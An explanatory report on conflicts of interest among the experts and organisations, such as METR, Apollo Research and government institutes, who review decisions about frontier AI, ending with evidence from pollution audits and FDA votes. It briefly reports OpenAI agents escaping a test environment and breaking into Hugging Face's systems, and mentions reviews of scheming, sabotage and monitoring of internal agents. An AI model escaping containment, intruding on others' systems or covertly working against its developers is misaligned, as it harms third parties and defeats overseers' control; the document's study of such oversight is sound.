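# Conflicts of interest among the experts who review decisions about advanced AI

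## Which decisions about advanced AI do experts review, and who has reviewed them?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, build these models and decide how far to train them, who may use them and when to put them on sale. A bad decision can do damage outside the company. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) escaped OpenAI's closed test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

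A reviewer is anyone who judges a decision about frontier AI at the request of a company, a board or a government, from inside the company or outside it. Reviewers need to understand the models and see the evidence, and few people can do both. Most people with the necessary skill work for an AI company, depend on one for access, or hold a government clearance that limits what they may say. The people best placed to judge a decision therefore often have a stake in it. Whether their judgement still deserves trust depends on how strongly those ties influence them and on who else can check the work.

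### The decisions, and who makes them

Outsiders have mostly reviewed decisions to release models, which are the decisions the public hears about. The American and British governments' AI safety institutes (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. Private organisations also test models. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published summaries of its pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists its test of GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage.

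A company can use a model for its own research and operations well before releasing it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) treats this internal use as a high priority because companies increasingly give their strongest models safety-critical tasks and parts of AI research. OpenAI described one decision about internal use in July 2026. Staff had been running, on a limited scale and under monitoring, a model meant to work alone for very long periods (it had earlier disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry). The model behaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI itself decided to pause access, write new tests, add monitoring and then restore limited access.

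An even earlier decision is whether to continue a training run. Training can reward a model for habits that nobody wanted, and someone who tests only the finished model may never learn where those habits came from. OpenAI's agreements with outside organisations in November 2026 partly open this stage to review. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.

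Companies also set risk thresholds in advance, which are levels of capability or danger at which they have promised to take stronger precautions. Somebody then has to say whether a model, or the company's research as a whole, has reached one. On 5 November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR compared that estimate with Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration"; Mowshowitz quotes her remark in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, on thezvi. But Cotra had no power to declare it crossed. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company would publish its own account of where it stood, in a statement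 in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

The company also makes the final decision in the other cases, though a board committee may be able to overrule management. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the authority to delay a release, and its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. Requests for more data had held up models on other occasions, and Kolter reported no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, welcomed the testimony but noted that it lacked details of when and why the committee used its power. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have a say in who sits on the company's board, and Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could take serious or unresolved concerns to the trust.

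OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) presents outside reviewers as a source of additional evidence for claims about what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. The companies' own policies give them discretion over whether to seek that evidence. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic and Google DeepMind as promising external evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI as promising it "when available and feasible". The law has started to demand more. An Illinois statute, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with it, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to using qualified, independent external evaluators. Neither rule gives these outside reviewers decision-making power.

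### The reviewers

Company safety staff are the first to review a model and see the most. They write the risk reports that accompany powerful models and build safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Board committees are less directly involved, but they ask questions and sometimes request a delay.

An evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a company's models or examines its safety practices. METR, the evaluator that appears most often, began as a project of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and became a separate organisation in 2023. METR says it has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It also partners with the British government's institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office, so it both advises public bodies and reviews the companies they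 watch. Apollo Research specialises in scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Staff from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that does AI safety research, have joined METR in reviews of OpenAI. Transluce examines how well companies' own tests work, and Goodfire studies the internal workings of models. Anthropic has used the nonprofit SecureBio for tests related to biological and chemical weapons, and is arranging further tests with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture.

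Governments have their own testers. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which replaced the US AI Safety Institute in 2025. The British one was renamed the AI Security Institute the same year. Companies have worked with them largely by agreement. In September 2025 OpenAI called its work with CAISI a voluntary collaboration, in which CAISI attacked the company's ChatGPT Agent and OpenAI fixed the reported flaws within one business day. Some government reviewers also hold a security clearance, which lets them see classified information but restricts what they can tell anyone else.

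### Independence, expertise and access

A conflict of interest is a secondary interest, such as money, career or loyalty, that could sway a reviewer's judgement. An employee who owns shares in the company and must advise on whether to delay a profitable release has a conflict, whatever they advise. The conflict comes from the employee's position, so pointing it out does not accuse them of dishonesty.

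A reviewer is independent when no party with a stake in the decision can steer what the reviewer examines or concludes. Conflicts of interest are one way to lose that independence. A reviewer with no shares in the company, no salary from it and no friends there can also lose it, for example if the company picks which employees the reviewer may interview.

Expertise and access don't make a reviewer independent, though the three are easily confused when a company announces that respected specialists have examined its systems in depth. Clubic reports that Anthropic treats them as separate requirements, asking evaluators for specialist skill, real independence, access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish. A senior engineer at an AI company has the skill and access but isn't independent, while a university statistician with no ties to the industry may be fully independent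 but never see an internal document.

Expertise lets a reviewer recognize a weak argument. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of how the company had sampled and questioned users in a survey. A skilled reader can often make that kind of criticism without inside access. Access gives a reviewer more information to work with. Anthropic had estimated in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model that its progress had accelerated by 1.7 times. METR reached a higher figure in November because it could count models that Anthropic had not released. METR also saw both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, so it could judge that the public version understated the acceleration, as the Associated Press reported in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown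 calls, research group says*.

Anthropic and OpenAI choose who carries out the reviews and give them access, and experts have raised the companies' choice of reviewers as a concern about independence. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, also object to METR because of ties between Anthropic and the AI safety movement from which METR came. That objection would remain even if METR's staff knew more or had seen more.

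### Who reviewed what in 2026

Until 2026, evaluators mostly tested models from outside, by sending them questions and tasks over the internet. In an embedded assessment, evaluators work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Banks, nuclear plants and drug factories have long had inspectors on site. Charnock and colleagues date the first such assessment of a frontier AI company's internal systems to March 2026. Several more followed, and the evaluators' access varied considerably. The table covers five reviews in which outsiders worked, or are due to work, inside a company.

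| Company | Evaluator | People | Duration | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | 1 | Three weeks; results in March | Part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents |
| OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research | 3 | Six days on site, July and August | Behaviour of the agents that broke into Hugging Face |
| OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research | 2 | Three weeks, 21 July to 11 August | OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents |
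| Anthropic | METR | 6 | Ongoing, announced in October | Risk levels, incidents and the company's safety practices |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | 6 | Four months, agreed in November | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |

METR gives the headcount and length of both the March pilot and the later monitoring test at OpenAI. The exact dates of the monitoring test come from CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The reviewers in the Hugging Face investigation described their own work. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that two METR staff and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI. Apollo announced the size and length of its own project, and Mowshowitz relays both. The figure of six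 METR staff at Anthropic is slightly less well supported because it comes from Anthropic. METR did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

The five reviews covered two companies and had eighteen places for reviewers in total, with no more than six on any team. In March, one person carried out the outside check on Anthropic's monitoring, so no outside colleague was on site to catch any blind spots or loyalties that affected the result.

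The team also had little time, at most eighteen working days between three people over six days. OpenAI first gave them two days and then invited them back twice, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) OpenAI had requested the investigation and limited it to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The three could not question the model involved, and they had far too much material to read. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers, so some of the evidence was never directly examined by an outside human. Apollo's project is much larger, at twenty-four person-months if all six people stay for the full term.

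Fewer than eighteen people may also have filled the eighteen places. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, the two METR staff on the Hugging Face investigation, had earlier led a METR study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the access METR had for that study. Wiblin names Wijk and Cotra as the study's leaders and says it included the March pilot at Anthropic. The same two researchers therefore had leading roles in an outside review of four companies and then in the investigation of the year's best-known incident at one of them.

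Few others see what these people learn. The six METR staff at Anthropic work in isolation, so even METR researchers with other Anthropic projects cannot see their work. From 12 August to 29 October, a separate METR team studied how fast Anthropic was speeding up. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful from the published report, because it said the evidence could help other developers go faster. McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. Outsiders have to trust a few METR researchers about the parts they cannot see.

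Other reviews are under way or planned. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors alongside Apollo. Goodfire will monitor training runs and help OpenAI's researchers fix unwanted behaviour, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of the tests OpenAI runs on a model after its main training. More reviewers will therefore see more evidence, but mostly about models and safeguards. Transluce is to receive information about how OpenAI gets from test results to a release decision only in a follow-on assessment of about eight weeks, which the two organisations intend to hold in early 2027.

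## Which conflicts of interest do reviewers have, and which should disqualify them?

Anthropic wants its outside evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it for money or operations, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Taken literally, the second condition would rule out everyone, because an evaluator who uses Anthropic's offices, computers and documents depends on Anthropic to do the work. A workable rule has to specify which ties matter and how large they must be to count. Under such a rule, a reviewer is unconflicted if they have no tie above a stated threshold to any party that gains or loses by the decision. Those parties include rival companies, since a delay to one company's model helps the others sell theirs.

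### The ties reviewers have

Salary and shares create the most direct conflicts of interest. The Anthropic employees who write the company's risk reports depend on it for their salaries, and AI companies commonly pay staff partly in shares. Employees whose report delays a profitable model may lose money and annoy the colleagues who built it.

Outside evaluators may have clients instead of an employer. Apollo Research explains in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks clients to pay a fair market price, because it wants evaluation to grow into an established industry. Its fee can't depend on what it finds, but a client who dislikes the findings can hire someone else next time. Anthropic also pays Accenture directly for its work. METR takes no money from AI companies but accepts "significant free tokens". Tokens are the units of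 text by which companies charge for the use of their models. METR uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so the companies are covering a cost that donors would otherwise have to meet.

The hope of a future job at a company can sway a reviewer who has no current tie to it. Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, has written that METR competes with the leading AI companies to hire the people it needs. A METR researcher could therefore plausibly go on to work for the company under review. The same worry applies to officials. In March 2026 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, posted that the Biden administration's AI staff had gone to Anthropic as soon as they left office. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign site, reported the post approvingly. The moves don't show that anyone favoured Anthropic while in government, but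 officials still in post can see from them where a career can lead.

An evaluator may also depend on the company's goodwill for future access. In October 2026 SecureBio was reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and needed Anthropic's approval to publish. According to CNA, Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. METR worked under a similar constraint that month. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the three reviewers changed none of their conclusions. That is reassuring, but a reviewer who knows about a veto may soften a draft before the company sees it, and a list of redactions would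 not show this.

Friendships are harder to recognise and police than family ties. The AI publication Transformer doesn't let reporters directly cover an AI company that employs their spouse, but it doesn't disclose friendships (*Editorial standards and ethics*, 2025). Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, treats a grant as a possible conflict if the staff member responsible for investigating it is a friend of the recipient. Open Philanthropy's broader rule makes more sense for reviewers of frontier AI because the field is so small, and a reviewer may find it much harder to embarrass a close friend than to lose a few hundred dollars.

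Funders can link a reviewer to a company the reviewer has never dealt with. Ben Buchanan advised the Biden White House on AI while on leave from Georgetown University, which kept paying his salary and was reimbursed by the government. His research centre there had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. Open Philanthropy's main donors included Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who had invested in Anthropic's first funding round. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) traced these links and noted that Buchanan worked on limits to chip exports that Anthropic later supported. Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The newspaper conceded that donors often choose people who already agree with them, so the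 overlap is weak evidence of influence.

Political loyalty matters most for government testers. President Trump dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a hoax before endorsing outside audits at the end of September, as Eastland reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (2026). An official at CAISI who found a serious danger earlier that month would have had to contradict the president. Politicians can also decide which testers get access to models. The Trump administration blocked American companies from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models, and lifted the block only on 11 October, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

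### Is a strong opinion a conflict of interest?

Many of the best-known experts have publicly committed themselves to positions on AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, signed a letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that surpasses human intelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* reported more than 1,500 signatures at the time. In October 2026, both men joined about 400 scientists in a letter calling for an international body to oversee how companies contain AI systems with advanced hacking skills. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, did not sign the October letter and attributes the recent security incidents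 mainly to engineering failures.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which needs experts to review a politically charged science, distinguishes opinions from conflicts of interest. Under its policy, a person who believes a view is correct and doesn't stand to gain from it personally has no conflict of interest. The IPCC calls a strongly held view a bias, and deals with it by putting people with different perspectives on the same team. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, make much the same distinction.

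As a starting point, it seems right not to disqualify reviewers for their opinions. People who know a subject well usually have opinions about it, and a rule against opinions would favour candidates who had never looked closely or who had kept quiet. But people can acquire a personal stake in their opinions over time. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that builds guardrails for AI agents and can raise money more easily when donors think agents are dangerous. LeCun spent years as a senior scientist at Meta, which gains if regulators think the dangers are ordinary engineering problems. Both may be sincere, but each would still have something to lose by changing his mind.

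A useful test is whether the reviewer has already answered the question before the panel. Someone who signed the superintelligence letter has a settled view on whether a company should begin a training run intended to produce superintelligence, and ought to step aside from that decision. The signature has little bearing on whether a model's filter against bioweapons advice works, so a panel reviewing the filter could include both signatories and sceptics.

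### A worked example: $2 million in shares

Suppose a reviewer holds $2 million of an AI company's shares, and an adverse finding would cut their value by 5%. Reporting that finding honestly would cost the reviewer 0.05 × $2,000,000 = $100,000.

The whole $100,000 is at stake only if the reviewer decides alone. On a panel, one candid vote might raise the chance of an adverse finding from 40% to 60%. That vote would have an expected cost of 0.20 × $100,000 = $20,000, which is still a lot of money.

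A reviewer who stays silent can lose money too. Suppose the reviewer has found a flaw that, if left alone, has a 10% chance of causing an accident that cuts the share price by 40%. The expected loss from staying silent is 0.10 × 0.40 × $2,000,000 = $80,000. If speaking up would prevent the accident, a reviewer who intends to keep the shares loses only $20,000 on balance by doing so. A reviewer who can sell before any accident avoids the $80,000 loss, so the full $100,000 loss from speaking up is a reason to stay silent. Shares that are easy to sell can therefore create a worse incentive than shares the reviewer can't sell.

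Anthropic listed its shares at $83 each on 19 November 2026, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Owners of a private company's shares usually have to wait for occasional chances to sell. Experts who hold Anthropic shares can now check their value daily and sell them once any lock-up (a period after a listing in which insiders agree not to sell) ends, so they have less excuse for keeping them while reviewing the company. They need to sell before the review begins, though, because someone bound to confidentiality generally can't lawfully trade on an unpublished finding that would move the price.

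A public price also shows how the market reacts to a review, though not very clearly. Fortune reported that the shares fell below the $83 offer price within a week and stood about 45% above it by 4 December. A reviewer with $2 million of shares at the offer price would have gained about $900,000, and ordinary swings in the market could easily hide a 5% fall caused by a review. The price might even rise. METR published its finding about Anthropic's faster progress while the company was preparing for its Wall Street debut. The finding gave people who worry about losing control of AI reason for alarm, but an investor could have taken it as good news about future products.

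The listing also means many people will own a little of Anthropic through a pension or index fund, often without knowing it. Transformer bans its staff from holding AI-related funds or individual shares in companies it covers, but allows broader index funds. American ethics rules let federal officials work on a matter involving a listed company if they hold no more than $15,000 of its shares. That exemption doesn't cover shares in private companies, so a CAISI official with a small Anthropic holding may be able to use it only since the listing. The 5% fall in the example would cost someone with $15,000 of shares $750. Federal rules on health research set a lower threshold. Berkeley Madonna's *FCOI Policy* (2023), one company's version of those rules, puts it at $5,000 for listed shares and the past year's pay combined, so the same fall would cost at most $250. Such limits are easy to evade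 if they cover only one person's account. ETR's *Financial Conflict of Interest (FCOI) Policy* therefore requires researchers to also disclose the interests of a spouse or domestic partner and of dependent children.

### The dispute over METR

The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Sacks and other critics question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR employs former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Barnes worked at the last two, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*.

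Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, alleged in September 2026 that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help to fund Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, two philanthropic organisations that support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* relayed the allegation without checking it. The article also reported that Coefficient Giving's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Daniela Amodei, the sister of Anthropic's chief executive.

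METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. It refuses donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. Its money comes from many donors, who committed $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving appears on its published list of supporters, though the list is incomplete. Moskovitz answered that a foundation holds all the Anthropic shares and that he doesn't personally benefit from them. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, added that the shares hadn't literally gone to Coefficient Giving.

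METR's reply deals well with direct payments, but it doesn't cover early investors, who are neither employees nor executives. METR's list of supporters includes Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, and money recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn. Anthropic named both men as investors when it announced its first funding round in 2021. So the critics are right that some of METR's money comes from early Anthropic investors, even if the particular chain Bass describes is unproven.

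Moving shares into a foundation removes the owner's private gain, but organisations that depend on the foundation's grants would still have reason to care about the share price. Protos cites a Forbes estimate that the donated stake was at most 0.8% of Anthropic. A 0.8% stake would be worth about $7.7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, and a 5% fall would leave the foundation with about $386 million less to give away.

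METR's published work gives some evidence that it isn't eager to please Anthropic. METR faulted the survey in Anthropic's risk report, and in May 2026 it objected that the company had overlooked a way AI could greatly speed up research. But Bass also alleges that talk of AI doom raises the value of Anthropic's shares. On that theory, a warning from METR would help the company as much as praise would, so METR's findings about Anthropic alone can't test it. Comparing how METR treats Anthropic and OpenAI when both give it similar access would be a better test, and so would having a reviewer from outside METR's circle repeat some of the work.

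The charge about effective altruism extends well beyond METR. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good by weighing evidence and probabilities, and its supporters generally favour slowing AI development because they fear human extinction. Eastland reported that many safety reviewers' ties to the movement had threatened to make outside evaluation unacceptable to Trump. Some researchers and journalists who might be expected to check one another's claims also share a donor. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 to Epoch, a nonprofit that measures AI progress. Coefficient Giving also provides most of Transformer's funding.

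The beliefs of effective altruism are a bias in the IPCC's sense, and a panel can balance them by including people who disagree. But effective altruism is also a network of employers, donors and friends, and a reviewer who breaks with it may lose grants or jobs, which creates a conflict of interest. Effective altruism can sway a reviewer for or against AI companies. A wish to slow AI down would make the reviewer harsh towards all of them, while loyalty to Anthropic's investors would make the reviewer lenient towards Anthropic.

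The critics have interests of their own. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* pointed out that Sacks, a venture capitalist, made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies. He has also dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". His interests don't make him wrong about METR's ties. Those ties are a good reason for METR to publish its funders' stakes in AI companies and for someone else to check its most important findings, but they don't justify excluding METR while so few organisations could replace it.

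### Disclosure, recusal, balancing and exclusion

Disclosure is the least disruptive remedy, since the reviewer keeps working and readers learn about the tie. METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest in its assessments. Readers then have to guess how much to discount the findings, and psychologists have found that disclosure can make advice worse. Other institutions treat disclosure as a first step. RAND's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Public Health Service-Funded Research* (2026) requires the research organisation to review the interests its investigators disclose, manage any conflicts and report them.

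Recusal means stepping aside from a particular decision because of a conflict of interest. Apollo recuses anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating it, and its published norms set no minimum amount. It also refuses grants and investments, outside its contracts, from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. These are strong rules for individuals, but they can't remove the conflict created by the fees Apollo earns from the companies it evaluates, because the whole organisation would have to step aside from that work.

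Balancing keeps people with ties or opinions on the panel and adds others whose ties or opinions differ. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires committees that advise the American government to be fairly balanced in the points of view they represent. Balance works better for opinions than for money. If a panel pairs an Anthropic shareholder with an OpenAI shareholder, their competing interests offset each other, but both would lose money if the panel found that the whole industry should slow down.

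Exclusion keeps a person with a conflict of interest off the panel entirely, but the bodies that use it allow exceptions. Under American law, the National Academies may not appoint someone with a relevant conflict to a committee that advises the government unless they judge the conflict unavoidable and promptly disclose it to the public. The IPCC allows an exception for a person who can make a unique contribution, if it can manage the conflict without harming the report. It must then publish the conflict and its reasons for the exception.

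Federal officials face criminal penalties under section 208 of title 18 of the US Code if they take part personally and substantially in a matter that affects their own financial interests. The ban also covers matters that affect the interests of a spouse, a minor child, or an organisation with which the official is negotiating a job. The appointing official can waive the ban in writing if the interest is too small to be likely to affect the person's work. Members of advisory committees can also receive a waiver if the government's need for them outweighs the potential conflict. A CAISI official with the $2 million holding would have to sell, step aside or obtain a waiver. An evaluator from a private organisation could hold the same shares without breaking this law, because it covers only people who work for the government.

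Proposals for AI would fill that gap by agreement or by new standards. In a September 2026 letter, Hinton and more than 100 other researchers asked that frontier AI companies not own or govern evaluators or have other significant business with them, and that no reward depend on the findings. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors must be free from commercial and political influence. They call for compulsory disclosure of financial relationships and for cooling-off periods, during which a reviewer may not join a company they reviewed or review one they left. Apollo's recusal rule covers individuals' financial interests, but Brundage and colleagues also address those of the auditing organisation. They want standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less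 dependent on the companies they audit. Some of the paper's co-authors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce and would have to follow these rules themselves.

Together, these rules suggest that reviewers should be disqualified from writing or voting on the conclusion if they work for the company or a rival, hold shares above a small threshold, have a spouse employed there, are discussing a job there, or receive pay that depends on the findings. Each of these gives the reviewer's household a stake in one answer. Reviewers who receive fees, free credits or indirect funding should disclose them and work alongside a second reviewer without those ties, since a ban would remove most existing evaluators. Reviewers' opinions should be balanced by including people with different views, but that isn't enough when a reviewer has already taken a public position on the exact decision.

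### Screening 40 candidates

The table uses invented numbers for a pool of 40 candidates to show how much expertise these choices can exclude. It lists each person under their most serious tie, and "experience" means having helped to train a frontier model. The strict rule removes anyone with any tie, including a signature on a public letter about AI. The lenient rule removes anyone who works at an AI company, has a spouse or partner who does, or owns more than $15,000 of shares in one, and it asks everyone else to disclose their ties.

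| Most serious tie | Candidates | With experience | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works at an AI company | 10 | 10 | Out | Out |
| Left a company but holds over $15,000 of its shares | 6 | 6 | Out | Out unless they sell |
| Spouse or partner works at a company | 3 | 2 | Out | Out |
| Employer gets fees or free credits from a company | 5 | 3 | Out | In |
| Main funder has a stake in a company | 4 | 1 | Out | In |
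| Signed a public letter, no financial tie | 4 | 1 | Out | In |
| No known tie | 8 | 1 | In | In |
| Total | 40 | 24 | 8 remain | 21 remain, or 27 after sales |

The strict rule leaves eight people, only one of whom has helped to train a frontier model. If that person misunderstands a technical point, nobody else on the panel is likely to notice. The lenient rule leaves 21 people, six of whom have that experience. If the six former employees sell their shares, the pool grows to 27 and the number with experience rises to 12, although selling shares doesn't end any loyalty they feel to their former employers.

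The totals don't show that, before any sales, five of the six experienced people the lenient rule lets in have a tie or a public commitment. A chair who picked the panel for technical skill alone would end up with almost no one free of conflicts, even though eight such people were available.

A panel could instead take all eight people without ties, add two experienced candidates under an exception like the National Academies', and publish those two members' conflicts. Three of its ten members would then have trained a frontier model, and the two with conflicts could not outvote the rest. The panel could also question the ten company employees without giving them a vote. It would learn a lot from them but would need enough expertise of its own to notice what they left out.

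## How much do conflicts of interest change expert judgement?

Limits on experts' shares, fees and family ties are based on the assumption that these interests change what experts conclude. Researchers have measured this effect in pollution audits, drug approvals, medical research and accounting. Its size varies a great deal, and some of the best-known figures combine the influence of money with other causes, such as a company's choice of expert or its control over what gets published.

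### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, with three visits and laboratory tests, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

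Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tried a different system with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly selected about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and required each to accept a randomly assigned auditor. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, so the plant could not reward a lenient report or punish a harsh one. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

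The researchers also repeated readings at plants that still hired their own auditors, and found that the ordinary system was unreliable. The auditors reported 7% of airborne particle readings as above the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system cut these false readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

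About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings usually vary). Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off the electricity, for extreme violations, so these plants had the most to fear from an honest report. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. A few extreme readings at the comparison plants also make the estimate larger, and it drops to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped.

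Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each part of the package contributed. The sample was too small to test the parts one by one, and the parts depend on one another. If nobody repeated the readings, an auditor could take a higher fee without reporting more accurately. Repeat readings would do less good if plants could still hire auditors known for leniency. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution at the treated plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations. That suggests the bonus had an effect of its own, but all the treated plants' auditors became eligible for it at the same time, so something else could have caused the rise.

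The experiment is the strongest evidence that changing auditors' incentives can change their reports, but it changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of payment. An AI company that stopped paying its evaluators but still chose them would be making only one of those changes. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people who repeat the readings might eventually collude with the auditors.

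### Votes on new drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often asks committees of outside experts whether it should approve a drug. Members vote on the record and disclose their financial ties, so researchers can compare how members with and without ties voted on the same question. The company whose drug is under review is called the sponsor.

In *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, Lurie and colleagues (2006) reviewed the transcripts of 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of them, at least one voter declared a conflict. At the meetings where a comparison was possible, voters with a tie to any affected company were 10% more likely to favour the drug than voters without one (55% instead of 50%, for example). Excluding everyone with a tie would have made the vote less favourable at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but it wouldn't have reversed any outcome.

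Voters with ties to a rival company were 20% more likely to support the sponsor's drug, while ties to the sponsor had no clear effect. Lurie and colleagues could use only 11 meetings for the sponsor comparison, so they could easily have missed a real effect.

Pham-Kanter (2014) used far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. Members with ties only to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour compared with members without ties. If members without ties split evenly, about 60% of those with ties only to the sponsor would vote in favour. That fits the ten-percentage-point figure from a later talk by the same researcher, reported in AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened*. Members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone had nearly five times the odds of members without ties, which would mean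 about 83% in favour on the same assumption.

Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors did not vote detectably differently from members with no ties, according to Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014). Members who took honoraria (fees for talks and similar work) from both sides had lower odds of supporting the sponsor. An expert with several clients may lose little by annoying one of them. But the difference between members with one tie and those with many is uncertain. The odds ratio for members with ties to both sides was 1.16, and its p-value of 0.48 implies a plausible range of roughly 0.8 to 1.75. That range includes 1.49, the estimate for members with one tie, so the two groups may not differ.

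METR and Apollo both work with several AI companies, so Pham-Kanter's result is mildly reassuring when they judge one company's model. That reassurance doesn't extend to questions that affect all their partners in the same way, such as whether the whole industry should slow down.

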